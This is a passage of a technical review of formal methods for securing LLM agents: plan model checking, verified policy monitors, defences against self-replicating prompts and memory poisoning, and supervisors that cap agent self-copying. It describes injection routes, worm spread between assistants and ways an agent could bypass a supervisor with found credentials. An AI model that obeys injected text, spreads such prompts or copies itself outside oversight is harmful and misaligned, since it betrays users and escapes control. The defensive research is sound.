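If a property holds on all paths of the machine, it therefore holds on all paths of the plan. The free choices are safe in this sense, but they make the checker reject some good plans. Suppose a plan loops over three fixed recipients and sends each a report. The machine includes a run that leaves the loop immediately, so "on all paths, eventually send a report" is false for the machine, although the plan always sends three. The machine also includes a run that never leaves the loop. Unless the checker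 assumes loops end, it will reject every looping plan under the rule AF(done), which requires the plan to finish. Nikolaou and colleagues accept some false alarms because each often adds only one more round of repair before any tool has run.

The safety argument does not cover formulas that begin with E, because a path that exists only in the machine can make "on some path, eventually" true. For example, a plan that changes a password only if 1 is greater than 2 would pass a check that the change is possible. CaMeLoT uses E formulas for tasks with conditions, and passing one is weaker evidence than passing an A formula.

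### What CaMeLoT caught

Nikolaou and colleagues could fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for the AgentDojo benchmark in CTL. The other six depend on facts that exist only at run time, such as who has access to a shared file. CaMeLoT treats a value as tainted if its trustworthiness depends on such facts.

The researchers then ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner. In 22 tasks, the plan would not have done what the user wanted under either system. On the other 75, both systems allowed 42 plans and blocked 17, and they disagreed on 16. The tasks contained no injections and the researchers had switched off repair for rule violations, so every blocked plan was an attempt at a legitimate request. The experiment measures how often the two systems agree and how often they block legitimate requests, but not how well they resist attacks.

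Another test used the security-alert agent and seven rules. The researchers wrote one safe plan with eight tool calls and made seven unsafe variants, each breaking one rule. One variant isolated a computer without approval, and another never closed its ticket. CaMeLoT caught all seven. A simplified version of CaMeL that only tracked taint caught one, which passed a tainted network address to a blocking tool. The researchers deliberately chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL's checks on single calls can express, so the result illustrates what CTL adds but is not a fair comparison of the two systems.

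In four other cases, the language model wrote the plans itself. The bad plans came from bad requests, such as one from a user who was short of time and told the agent to skip the approval. CaMeLoT rejected all four plans, and the simplified CaMeL rejected none.

One of the seven rules, AF(isolate_host), requires every plan to isolate the computer. That is appropriate when the computer really is compromised. But applied to every alert, the rule would reject a sensible plan that investigates first and leaves the computer alone if the alert is false.

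### Keeping the conditions in the proof

Free choices are too coarse when a rule depends on a number or a date. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, keep the conditions in the proof. Their planner writes a graph in which each transition has a guard, a condition that must hold before the agent may take it. At each point *s*, the system computes a formula Σ(s) that describes everything known about the plan's variables. Dafny, an automated program verifier, then tries to prove for each tool call with guard *g* and precondition *P*, and for each branching point with guards g₁ to gₙ:

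Σ(s) ∧ g ⟹ P (the agent never calls the tool with invalid arguments);

Σ(s) ⟹ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ (the agent can always take some branch).

The verifier also has to prove that every path to an end state satisfies the policy. In one example, a plan for an airline agent looks up a booking, cancels it if it is at most 24 hours old and otherwise refuses. The two branches cover every case, but the plan omits a check the policy requires, that the passenger has not already flown. The verifier therefore rejects the plan before the agent accesses the booking.

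These proofs assume that each tool works as described, and they do not ensure that the agent follows the plan. In CaMeL, an interpreter executes the plan, but Soteria normally gives the plan to a language model as guidance, and that model may call other tools. In tests by He and colleagues on 50 airline tasks, agents with unverified plans broke the rules 13 times with GPT-5.4-mini and 27 times with Gemini 3 Flash. Verifying the plans reduced these counts only to 10 and 24, while adding a runtime monitor reduced both to zero.

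The monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations, so a working monitor should produce zero violations. The task-completion figures are more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative, apparently because the plan gives the agent a way to continue after the monitor blocks a call. The tasks involved customer service, so these results don't measure resistance to attacks.

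Long plans remain a problem. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study that had model-checked plans for realistic long tasks, such as software repairs with hundreds of actions. CaMeLoT's coarse machines help limit the number of states, but nobody has yet demonstrated them on plans that long.

### Extracting rules from the request

An operator's standing rules do not include the user's specific request, so a plan that summarises the wrong email can satisfy all of them. CaMeLoT can therefore derive extra properties from that request.

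The language model fills in one of ten fixed forms, which Nikolaou and colleagues call typed obligations. Examples are "*a* happens on every path", "*b* happens only after *a*" and "the plan has no side effects except these". Ordinary code then rejects any obligation that names an unknown tool and translates the rest into CTL, so the model doesn't write CTL itself.

For comparison, the researchers asked four models to write CTL directly. GPT-4.1 nano produced entirely valid formulas for only 12 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, mostly because it invented names. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 96, and for all 97 with the fixed forms. The forms therefore make little difference to validity for a capable model, and a valid formula can still mean the wrong thing.

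Haiku named exactly the right set of state-changing tools in its obligations for 85 of the 97 tasks. The researchers accepted three more in which the model correctly treated an action as conditional, leaving nine errors. The score does not cover the order of the calls or their arguments.

Even an obligation that counts as correct can be weak. One banking task is to check recent transactions and change the password if something looks suspicious. CaMeLoT derives

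AG(get_transactions ⟹ EF(update_password)),

which says that after checking the transactions, the plan can still change the password. A plan that changes it every time satisfies this formula, and so does a plan that never looks at the transactions. Further obligations could exclude these plans, but someone would have to notice that they were missing.

### VeriGuard and the proof of a policy

A proof can also cover the rule that a monitor enforces. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, start from a rule in English, such as "the agent may not email anyone outside the company". A language model turns it into a Python function *p* that allows or denies an action, and also writes conditions that *p* should meet. After a round of clarifying questions and automatic tests, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove

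{C_pre} p {C_post}.

This notation, a Hoare triple, means that if C_pre holds when *p* starts, then *p* finishes and C_post holds afterwards. For the email rule, C_post could be the condition that *p* returns "allow" only if every address in its input belongs to the company.

At run time, VeriGuard uses another language model to extract that list of addresses for *p* from a record of the agent's inputs and outputs. If an attacker's text causes this model to omit an outsider's address, *p* correctly approves the shorter list and the proof remains valid, but the email still goes to the outsider. A monitor that reads the recipients from the tool call itself, as Progent does, avoids this weakness.

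In tests on the ASB benchmark with four language models, no attack succeeded against VeriGuard or against a simpler guardrail, in which a language model judged directly whether an action broke the rules. But agents completed more tasks with VeriGuard, averaging 63.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash against 40.2% with the guardrail. When VeriGuard only blocked offending actions, without asking the agent to replan, the completion rate was 38.1%, so the advantage seems to come from replanning. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attacks stopped succeeding before they added the formal proof, so the experiments do not show that the proof itself made the agents safer.

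Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user checking the conditions, because a language model wrote them. That check is important because the model also sees an earlier draft of the function, and the system may respond to a failed proof by changing the conditions instead of the code.

### Code written so that another component can prove it harmless

In a theoretical proposal from March 2026, researchers at Microsoft and three universities combine two AIOracles into one. An AIOracle is their term for any AI system that first learns from data and then answers prompts. The "creative" component writes a program for the user's request and is responsible for keeping it provable. The "boring" component tries to prove that the program meets a written set of requirements, called a constitution. The agent runs the program only if the proof succeeds. Otherwise, the user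 gets an empty result.

No checker can decide such questions for arbitrary programs, so the creative component has to write code with enough structure and documentation for a proof. CaMeL's restricted Python similarly keeps plans simple enough for CaMeLoT to analyse.

The researchers define security as cryptographers do, through a game. An attacker chooses the prompt and the surrounding text, and wins if the result violates a condition φ. The condition splits into two parts,

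φ = φ_harmless ∧ φ_helpful.

By their theorem, the combination is secure for φ if the boring component judges harmlessness reliably and the creative component is reliably helpful. This seems to need a further assumption. Suppose the creative component always writes code that is helpful but harmful. Both components then meet the theorem's conditions, but the boring one rejects everything and the user never gets an answer. The theorem must either count an empty result as acceptable or assume that the creative component usually writes harmless code.

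The researchers also say that no program can compute φ. In practice, the boring component can only prove that code meets the formal requirements someone has written in place of φ.

### Can a language model write the specification?

Writing those requirements by hand is slow, but the evidence so far is against having a language model write them without review. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that wrote access rules from a single prompt. Of the policies meant to deny something, 62.5% were semantically wrong. Some set the default to "not allowed" but contained no rule that prohibited the action. Another typical error turned a permission for "the assigned nurse" into a permission for every nurse. Such rules compile without errors, and *NOMOS* (2026) points out that a deterministic gate applies a faulty rule as strictly as a good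 one.

A successful proof does not reveal the error either. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 1,403 C programs from programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. They gave language models each program with its task description, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a formal specification. A faithful specification should make verification fail on a wrong program. Some wrong programs passed anyway, either because the specification was too weak to expose the error or because the model had copied the program's mistaken behaviour into it. More elaborate prompting did not fully solve the problem. VeriGuard may have the same problem, because the model that writes its conditions can see the code.

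One way to catch such errors is to translate the specification back into English. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) formalise a statement, translate the result back, formalise that translation, and use a formal tool to test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. A mismatch is a useful warning, but the test can miss errors. If the first formalisation is wrong and the translation describes it accurately, the second will contain the same error and the test will pass.

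Comparing the English texts avoids this problem. In *claimcheck* (2026), by Amster, Baker and colleagues, one model describes the specification without seeing the original requirement, and another compares the description with the requirement. The benchmark includes 182 faulty Dafny specifications that all pass verification. Each method's score is the average of the share of correct specifications it accepts and the share of faulty ones it catches. Across four formal languages, the two-step method scored between 87.9% and 93.1%, compared with 79.6% to 84.0% for a single model that saw both the requirement and the specification.

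Most of the improvement came from accepting more of the correct specifications. On Lean statements, the two-step method caught 88.4% of the faulty ones, while a single model with better instructions caught 95.9%. Accepting more correct specifications but missing more faulty ones is a bad tradeoff for security rules, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to review, while a missed error can leave the agent unprotected. The benchmark consists of textbook programs and competition mathematics, so the rates for agent policies may differ.

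Human review is feasible for standing rules because an operator can reuse them for every task. He et al. had a language model draft the rules for each of their three benchmarks, then checked them clause by clause against the written policy. This took a few hours per benchmark, for sets of 24 to 41 formulas. They still found wrong and missing rules when they audited the results, so one review was not enough.

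Nobody will spend hours reviewing the obligations that CaMeLoT extracts from a single request. CaMeLoT adds them to the standing rules without replacing any, so a wrong obligation cannot make a forbidden plan acceptable. But it can still do harm through the repair loop. If the model wrongly concludes that Alice wants an email sent, the checker will reject the correct plan, and the planner may add the email. A builder can prevent this by showing Alice, before the plan runs, any action that a repair has added.

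## Stopping a prompt from copying itself between agents

A checked plan and a runtime monitor protect one assistant while it works on one task. A self-replicating prompt can remain in Alice's notes file after the task ends, or reach Bob's assistant in a message. The proofs described so far mostly do not cover these routes.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated Morris II, an early self-copying prompt, on simple email assistants in 2024. Each assistant that processed an email containing the prompt leaked data and forwarded the prompt to the next assistant (*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, 2026). Later that year, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed a prompt spreading among the agents inside one application. Two later papers tested real agent frameworks. The attack in *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials and spread in chains of up to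 five hops. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) reported three-hop chains on each of three open-source frameworks, and another chain that crossed between frameworks.

All of these were controlled experiments. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the AgentWorm result does not show that such a prompt could spread across the internet. Zhang and colleagues found that the framework's own sandbox stopped their attack completely, but public configurations almost never enabled effective controls.

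### A tainted write, a later read and an action

Zha and Wang describe replication through stored text as three events in a fixed order. An agent writes text that an attacker has influenced to a carrier *f*, a model later reads that text, and the agent then takes a high-risk action:

W(f, t₁), R(f, t₂), A(t₃), with t₁ < t₂ < t₃.

The assistant saves part of the attacker's email to Alice's notes file on Monday. On Tuesday, a new session loads the file and emails the same text to Bob. An action is high-risk if it could store, spread or execute the text, such as writing to a file that loads automatically, messaging another agent or running a shell command.

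Days can pass between these events, so a filter that checks one turn at a time may find nothing wrong. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) describes the same danger in memory files and scheduled tasks, where the attacker needs no contact with the agent after planting the text.

Ordinary permissions don't depend on the order of events. Zha and Wang found that, on one framework, switching off messaging stopped the spread but left the text in the agent's files. Switching off file writing kept the text out of the files but did not stop the spread. Switching off both kept the text out of the files and stopped the spread, but Alice's assistant needs to write files and send messages to be useful.

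A builder also has to find all the carriers. Zha and Wang's automated analysis of source code found 31 in the three frameworks, 8 to 12 in each.

### How RTW-A breaks the sequence

*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups defences for agent memory by whether they act before the agent stores text, when it retrieves text, or just before it uses text in a decision. RTW-A, the defence Zha and Wang propose, acts at all three points.

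It distinguishes exposed reads from opaque reads. In an exposed read, a file's contents reach the model, or another component that decides or executes something. In an opaque read, trusted code processes the file and returns only a limited result, such as an error code or a hash. For example, if Alice's assistant runs a spell checker on a file, the read is opaque if the checker returns only the number of mistakes, but exposed if it returns the misspelled sentences, because the attacker could have written them.

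RTW-A treats the model's context as contaminated after an exposed read of untrusted content. As in information-flow control, it then labels everything the model writes as untrusted, whether or not that content influenced the output.

The rules depend on where the text is stored or comes from.

| Source or carrier | Example for Alice | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed configuration | the file that defines whom the assistant works for | the agent cannot write to it; an administrator changes it through a signed update |
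| Ordinary files | a draft or a downloaded report | the agent may write to them, but a model with high-risk tools may not read a tainted one |
| State of the current task | a list of steps still to do | write permission expires, and the state cannot contain tool calls or permission changes |
| Long-term memory | Alice's meeting preferences | only structured records that pass a fixed check may enter |
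| Outside content | emails, web pages, messages from other agents | the agent may read it, but the monitor then withdraws high-risk tools |

Zha and Wang call the first rule sealed configuration. The rule for long-term memory is typed promotion. The assistant puts anything it wants to remember in a store of candidates, which never loads automatically. Ordinary code then promotes a candidate *c* to trusted memory according to

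Promote(c) ⟺ Schema(c) ∧ Source(c) ∧ Scope(c) ∧ authority(c) ≤ A_max ∧ lifetime(c) ≤ T_max.

The candidate must have an approved structure, come from an allowed source and apply only where the policy permits. Its authority and lifetime must also stay within fixed limits. For example, a record might have fields for a person, a weekday and a time of day. "Bob, Tuesday, afternoon" fits, but no field can hold an instruction to forward the note to all contacts unless the builder adds a free-text field for remarks.

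Typed promotion is better at keeping out instructions than false facts. For example, an attacker's address can fit the format of a contact record. *MemPoison* (2026) identifies a related weakness in write-time checks. Some entries look harmless separately but do damage when an agent retrieves them together or in a particular situation. A check can block these entries only by blocking useful information too.

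Zha and Wang's rule for outside content is a fence like the one in Dongol's theorem, but they use it to prevent replication as well as leaks. The monitor restores the tools only after a new session starts or a procedure outside the model has cleared the content.

### The theorem applied to Alice's notes file

Zha and Wang's No Persistent Worm Propagation theorem has three main assumptions. The monitor must detect every exposed read and every high-risk action. Labels must stay with their carriers across sessions, even if someone renames a file. The monitor must also withdraw high-risk tools after an untrusted read. Under these assumptions, attacker-controlled content can never complete the sequence W, R, A, however many agents and carriers it passes through.

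The proof has two cases. In the first, the attacker's text comes from a carrier. Suppose Alice's notes file is an ordinary file that the assistant opens only when needed. On Monday, the assistant reads the email and saves part of it in the notes file. The monitor allows the write but labels the file as tainted. On Tuesday, a new session with all its tools available tries to open the file. The monitor finds the label and denies the read, so the text never reaches the model. If the assistant had also saved the text in a second file on Monday, the monitor would have labeled that file too, because the model had already read the email.

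Because this protection labels the whole file, one tainted line blocks all of Alice's earlier notes until someone clears it. An attacker could therefore make the assistant lose access to its notes without making it follow any instructions.

In the second case, the text arrives directly from outside, so the monitor has no earlier write to detect. When the assistant reads the email on Monday, the monitor allows the read, marks the context as contaminated and denies every high-risk action. The assistant can still summarise the email for Alice, but it cannot send the text to Bob. If the notes file loads automatically at the start of each session, the assistant cannot write to it either.

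Text in the model's context comes either from a carrier or directly from outside, so the two cases appear to cover everything. Messages from other agents count as outside content, so Bob's assistant treats everything from Alice's assistant as untrusted, and messages don't have to carry a label. The theorem covers the whole chain only if Bob's assistant also runs under RTW-A.

### Where the theorem and the rules disagree

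For the first case, Zha and Wang define a safe run. List the exposed reads (R) and tainted writes (W) of a file in order. The run is safe for that file if the list has the form

R … R W … W,

with every read before every write. No exposed read may ever follow a tainted write. But the rule that the monitor enforces is

f is tainted ∧ the read is exposed ∧ high-risk tools are available ⟹ deny.

This rule allows the read if the monitor has already withdrawn the tools. For example, Alice could open Monday's notes in a session that has no tools for sending or storing anything, and the list for the file would be W R. The monitor allows this run even though the definition forbids it, so the claim in the first case of the proof that the monitor denies the read is false here.

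The argument is easy to repair. The monitor denies the read if high-risk tools are available. Otherwise, the read contaminates the context, and the reasoning of the second case applies until a fresh session clears the context. The rule is also more useful than the definition because Alice can still ask what is in her notes.

The formula for the overall guarantee also needs correcting, because it forbids any high-risk action that comes after a tainted write and an exposed read of the same file, however much later. Suppose Alice opens the tainted notes on Tuesday in a session without tools, then starts a fresh session on Wednesday and has the assistant send an ordinary email. The formula forbids the email even though the attacker's text is no longer in the context. It should forbid only high-risk actions that the agent takes after the exposed read and before the context is next emptied.

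A more serious problem is that, in the proof, the monitor denies every high-risk action by a contaminated model, but the stated rules also let it ask for approval instead. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to send Bob a summary of the attacker's email. The summary quotes the injected instruction, and Alice approves it because it looks like the message she requested. The instruction then reaches Bob's assistant even though the monitor followed its rules.

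If Bob's assistant runs under RTW-A, it loses its high-risk tools when it reads the message, and the prompt can't spread further without Bob's approval. Each person in the chain must then approve the text, which makes replication much slower than automatic spread. But the rules still allow replication, whereas the theorem excludes it altogether. Requiring approval of the exact text, as in Dongol's safer monitor, doesn't close this gap, because the approved text can itself contain the instruction.

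Zha and Wang also list explicit approval among the procedures that can clear an untrusted label. If Alice's approval clears the summary's label, her assistant can save the summary as trusted text and load it the next day with all its tools available. A builder can avoid this by letting an approval authorise one message without changing the label on its text. To get the theorem's full guarantee, the builder must also remove the approval option for messages to other agents or restrict those messages to typed fields.

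The proof was written by hand and has not been machine-checked. A proof assistant would have rejected the first case, because the enforcement rule does not imply that the monitor denies the read. The experimental evidence is also thin. Zha and Wang tested the defence on one framework and report that it blocked all their attacks without disrupting legitimate work. They have not published task-completion rates or overhead measurements, and they are withholding the policy tables until the affected developers have responded. In the test, the memory gate also searched for patterns typical of injections, a check that the promotion formula does not include, so the test does not show how well the formal conditions work alone.

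### Agent memory with machine-checked proofs

Other researchers have used a computer to check at least part of their proofs about memory. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) presents TMA-NM, a monitor for one agent's memory. When the agent stores an item, the monitor records whether the item came from the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an untrusted outside source. It determines this from the channel the item arrived through, never from the item's text.

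Anything derived from an untrusted item remains untrusted. This matters because agents constantly rewrite what they store, and *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes summarising usually loses the record of where information came from. Louck calls his labels non-malleable because an attacker cannot improve a text's label by having the agent paraphrase it, having a trusted tool repeat it, or planting several copies that seem to confirm each other.

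Before a consequential action such as a payment, the monitor looks at the value that matters most for security, such as the payee. It allows the action if one of these conditions holds:

- no untrusted memory item led to that value;
- at least two independent trusted sources confirm it;
- the user has given a fresh authorisation for this exact action, which works only once.

If Alice's assistant remembers a payee from an old email, it could pay only after both the company's supplier register and the bank had confirmed the account. Two copies of the email would not count as confirmation.

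Louck described the system in TLA+, a language for modelling systems that change step by step, and checked it with the model checker TLC. The model has three memory slots and at most two sessions, and it requires two confirmations. TLC found no violation in any of its 3,270 reachable states. When Louck switched off the recording of origins, TLC found a violation. It also found one when the monitor judged items by their text or by a record of what they derive from. That failure took three steps: storing the untrusted text, paraphrasing it, and acting on it.

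A check of three slots does not cover an agent with thousands of memories. To go further, Louck defined a condition that includes the security requirement and had TLC start from every state that satisfies it, including states the system could never reach. Every possible next step preserved the condition. So if the condition holds at the start, it holds after any number of steps in a model of this size. Louck argues by hand that the same is true for any size, because the reasoning for each kind of step doesn't depend on the number of slots or sessions. This has not yet been fully proved by machine for every size.

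The result is less surprising than it may seem from the number of states, because the model allows an action only if it meets the security requirement. The proof mainly confirms that no other step can raise an item's authority. This is still useful, but the proof assumes that each item has the right origin, and ensuring that is the difficult part in a real system.

Louck tested the monitor with eight language models. Without a defence, 84% of direct attacks succeeded, as did 68% of those that first disguised the origin of the text. With TMA-NM, none did. The monitor also allowed every legitimate action that two trusted sources had confirmed. Louck has not measured how often two such sources exist in practice. Without them, the user has to confirm the action.

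TMA-NM does not prevent self-replication. If Alice asks her assistant to email Bob, the recipient comes from her request, so the monitor allows the message even if its body contains text from an untrusted memory. A builder could also treat the body as a security-relevant value, but most messages based on remembered emails would then need confirmation. Louck also excludes memory that several agents share.

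*PerMIT* (October 2026) applies the dual-LLM pattern to memory. A quarantined model searches the untrusted texts, and the planning model sees only their names, called handles. In one example, a web page plants an instruction in the agent's memory. In a later session, the user asks the agent to email a dentist's phone number to her sister. The planning model requests the number, receives a handle, and calls the email tool with that handle as the message body. A confirmation screen then shows a reviewer the exact text behind the handle. If the search has selected the planted instruction instead of the number, the reviewer can reject the email before it is sent.

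PerMIT has two main theorems. The first concerns sensitive tools. It guarantees that every argument is either something the user typed or something she approved, in exactly that form, for that tool. The second compares two runs with the same typed input and the same random choices, but possibly different untrusted memories. Let D(τ) be everything the program displayed in run τ together with the decisions on it, and B(τ) the planning model's operations, tool calls and replies. Then

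D(τ₁) = D(τ₂) ⟹ B(τ₁) = B(τ₂).

Injected text in memory can therefore affect the planning model only by changing what appears on the screen or what the reviewer decides. Lean has checked both theorems for one user and runs of any length, which goes further than Louck's check of a fixed size. The Lean files are currently available only on request.

Stopping the prompt then depends on the approvals, and a mistaken one can do lasting damage. An approval in PerMIT covers an exact text and a named tool, with no limit on time or purpose. Suppose Alice approves a message that quotes a self-replicating prompt. The prompt now counts as trusted, so the planning model may read it. If the model obeys the prompt, it can send the same text again, without another approval, to any address that Alice has typed or approved for email. Louck's single-use authorisations would prevent the repeats, but Alice would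 have to confirm more often.

In tests with four models, no attack succeeded when a language model made the approval decisions. This is weak evidence that those decisions were good, because even with a gate that approved everything, at most 10% of the attacks succeeded, and none did on two of the models.

PerMIT also lets users share memories, which creates another route between agents. Once enough users have approved an entry for a tool, others can use it with that tool without checking it. If a reviewer rejects an entry, a panel of later users decides whether to keep it. A paper proof bounds the chance that a poisoned entry becomes exempt from checking at 0.9% per attempt, given assumed error rates for the reviewers, but an attacker with many entries gets many attempts. In simulations, the risk rises when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, which seems likely if their agents run the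 same model. In PerMIT's own trial, where each community used a single family of models, none of twelve planted entries became exempt.

### When only some agents are protected

Alice cannot make Bob's company install a monitor, so it helps to know what partial protection achieves. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose each infected agent passes the prompt to 4 others, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5. One infection then causes 4 × 0.5 = 2 new ones on average. If a share *c* of all agents is protected, and protection always works, the average number of new infections falls to

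R = 4 × 0.5 × (1 − c) = 2(1 − c).

The spread dies out if R is below 1, which happens once more than half of the agents are protected.

| Share protected | New infections per infected agent | Average total, starting from one |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.5 | can grow through the population |
| 50% | 1.0 | borderline |
| 60% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 1.25 |

When R is below 1, the average total number of infected agents, including the first, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

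If protection sometimes fails, for instance because people approve infected messages, more agents need it. With a defence that blocks 80% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, R = 2(1 − 0.8c), so the protected share c must exceed 62.5% to bring R below 1. A defence that blocks only half of them cannot bring R below 1 even if every agent has it.

The calculation assumes random contact, where every agent is equally likely to receive the prompt next. Lee and Tiwari's simulation of a small town nearly meets this assumption, since its 10 to 50 agents talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The number of infected agents rose quickly and then levelled off, and the prompt reached every agent within about eleven turns. The prompt soon died out in a variant where it could not raise its own ranking in the agents' memories.

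Real agents do not choose their contacts at random. If the unprotected half all work for one company and mostly message each other, R inside that company is still close to 2, and protecting the other half does little for them. Protecting a random half may also fail to stop the spread if a few agents have far more contacts than the rest. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that the threshold for an epidemic falls toward zero in networks of this kind, called scale-free networks.

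Suppose a company's shared scheduling assistant exchanges messages with 100 other agents, half of them protected. If the prompt infects the scheduler, and each attempt to infect an unprotected agent again succeeds half the time, it spreads to 25 more agents on average. Protecting the scheduler prevents this, so a company that cannot protect every agent at once should start with those with the most contacts.

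## Stopping an agent from copying itself to other machines

Controlling the text that agents store and send does not stop program self-replication, which depends on different actions. Suppose Alice also uses a coding agent that can run shell commands and start helper agents. A working copy of it on another machine needs:

- the code of the program around the model;
- a model, either through an account with a provider or as a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
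- a computer to run on;
- credentials for the computer, the model and any tools;
- a started process.

To create a working copy of itself on another machine, an agent must copy its code, start a process and obtain credentials, so blocking any one of these steps is enough to stop it. Copying the code is hard to forbid because coding agents routinely copy files. Starting a process and obtaining credentials are rarer and easier to control.

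### What the tests have measured

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results from RepliBench, a benchmark of the skills needed for self-replication. Its tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on a new machine and keep their access to it.

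The Institute cautions that these tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and that the models it tested were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. In a real attempt, an agent would have to complete several steps in a row without being detected. An agent that succeeds at each of five steps 60% of the time would complete all five about 8% of the time, if the steps were independent and it had one try at each.

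Later evidence is mixed. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that the systems of the time could not combine the capabilities needed for a loss of control, in sequence and in real environments. In May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported experiments in which models copied themselves from machine to machine in chains. An October review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), compared two 2025 studies with conflicting results. Pan and colleagues tested a few integrated scenarios and found weak evidence that models can replicate, while Black and colleagues tested many component skills and found that models fell short. Neither study showed an agent replicating for long without human help against realistic obstacles.

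Both studies and the RepliBench figures predate the strongest models of late 2026, so a builder should not assume that an agent can't copy itself.

### Why no verifier can recognise every self-copying program

Cohen (1984) showed in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it would copy itself. Checking each program before the coding agent runs it therefore cannot always tell us which ones to reject.

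Suppose there were a procedure D that takes any program, always gives an answer, and is always right about whether the program copies itself. Someone could then write a program P that runs D on P and does the opposite of what D predicts:

P copies itself ⟺ D(P) = "does not copy itself".

If D classifies P as self-copying, P stops without copying anything. If D classifies P as not self-copying, P copies itself. D is wrong either way, so no such procedure exists. Keeping D secret doesn't help, because D would be wrong about P even if nobody ever wrote P.

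Watching what a program does, instead of reading its code, may not show whether its owner wants it to copy itself. Cohen points out that a compiler used to compile a new version of itself is a virus by his definition, although its owner wants it to do that. A coding agent that starts a helper may likewise make the same system calls as one that is replicating against its owner's wishes.

Evans (2017) concludes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the impossibility is a reason to redefine the problem rather than give up. One option is a verifier that sometimes rejects harmless programs, as CaMeLoT sometimes rejects good plans. Cohen's argument does not rule this out, but a verifier for arbitrary shell commands would probably reject too many of them to be useful. It is more practical to restrict starting a process, which every working copy needs to do. The program P can then run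 D and ignore its answer, but it still needs permission to start a copy.

### A proof that at most N instances run

Suppose that only a runtime monitor, called the supervisor, can start agent processes. The supervisor holds N start tokens (unrelated to a language model's text tokens), each of which permits one running instance. It removes a token from its store before starting an instance and returns the token only after that instance's process has ended.

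Let f be the number of free tokens and r the number of running instances. Initially, f = N and r = 0. The table lists how each possible step changes f and r.

| Step | Change in f | Change in r | Change in f + r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request with a free token, and the process starts | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Request with a free token, but the launch fails | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Request with no free token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
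| Process ends and the supervisor recovers the token | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Process ends but the supervisor loses the token | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Anything else the agent does | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. The sum f + r is N at the beginning, and no step increases it, so f + r ≤ N after any number of steps. The supervisor gives out a token only when it has one, so f is never negative. Therefore

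r ≤ N − f ≤ N.

With a limit of N = 3 instances, Alice's coding agent can run with two helpers, and the supervisor refuses a fourth instance no matter which of the three requests it. The argument doesn't depend on the model's output, so it holds for any model and any injected text.

The rule about returning tokens is easy to get wrong. If the supervisor accepts an agent's report that it has finished, the agent can keep running while f goes up by one, and the sum becomes N + 1. The same can happen if the supervisor assumes an instance has ended when it stops answering, since a machine that has lost its network connection may still be running. Losing a token is safe by comparison, because it leaves Alice with fewer helpers and can't take her over the limit.

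A builder also has to decide what counts as an instance, because one process can start others and can run many agents by holding a separate conversation with a model for each. Each token should therefore cover a whole sandbox, an isolated environment that includes every process started inside it. The supervisor should also limit the model calls from each sandbox.

The theorem limits how many instances run at once, but not the total over time. An agent could still stop on one machine and restart on another under the supervisor's control. If tokens cannot be reused, N tokens allow at most N starts in total. This limit is stricter, but somebody has to issue new tokens regularly.

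### Why approving each start is not enough

A monitor that judges each request to start an agent separately gives a much weaker guarantee than one that keeps a count. As with self-replicating prompts, growth depends on whether each agent produces more than one new agent on average. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) shows that if each agent makes b requests and the monitor approves each with probability p, the average is bp, so the population can grow without limit once p exceeds 1/b.

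Suppose each agent makes ten requests to copy itself and the monitor refuses 85% of them. Each agent still starts 1.5 copies on average, and a population that begins with one agent has about a 63% chance of never dying out. A fixed limit on the total number of copies started bounds the population at any approval rate.

*Token Budgets* (2026) represents a spending budget as a value in the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects code that would duplicate the value or spend it twice. This check applies to the source code, and it is still a conjecture that the compiled program always respects the limit.

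*L3M* (2026) limits what agents can pass on to agents they start. One of its theorems limits every descendant's permissions to those of the root agent, plus rights to the descendant's ancestors' own resources. Without that addition the theorem would be false, because a child can legitimately receive such rights. L3M's budget theorem covers only one round of lending from a parent to its children. Extending it to a whole run would require an invariant that later loans and returns preserve, like f + r ≤ N for start tokens.

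### No computers outside the supervisor

The token proof assumes that the agent can reach computing resources only through the supervisor. If Alice's coding agent finds a password for a cloud account in a configuration file, it can rent a server and start a copy of itself there. The supervisor's count stays correct for the machines it controls but doesn't include this copy. The agent could also bypass the supervisor through a build service that automatically runs new code, or through a second agent with fewer restrictions.

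The supervisor therefore has to control the network as well as process creation, and the agent must not hold credentials that work elsewhere. The supervisor also has to handle requests one at a time, keep its count through a restart, and prevent the agent from changing that count.

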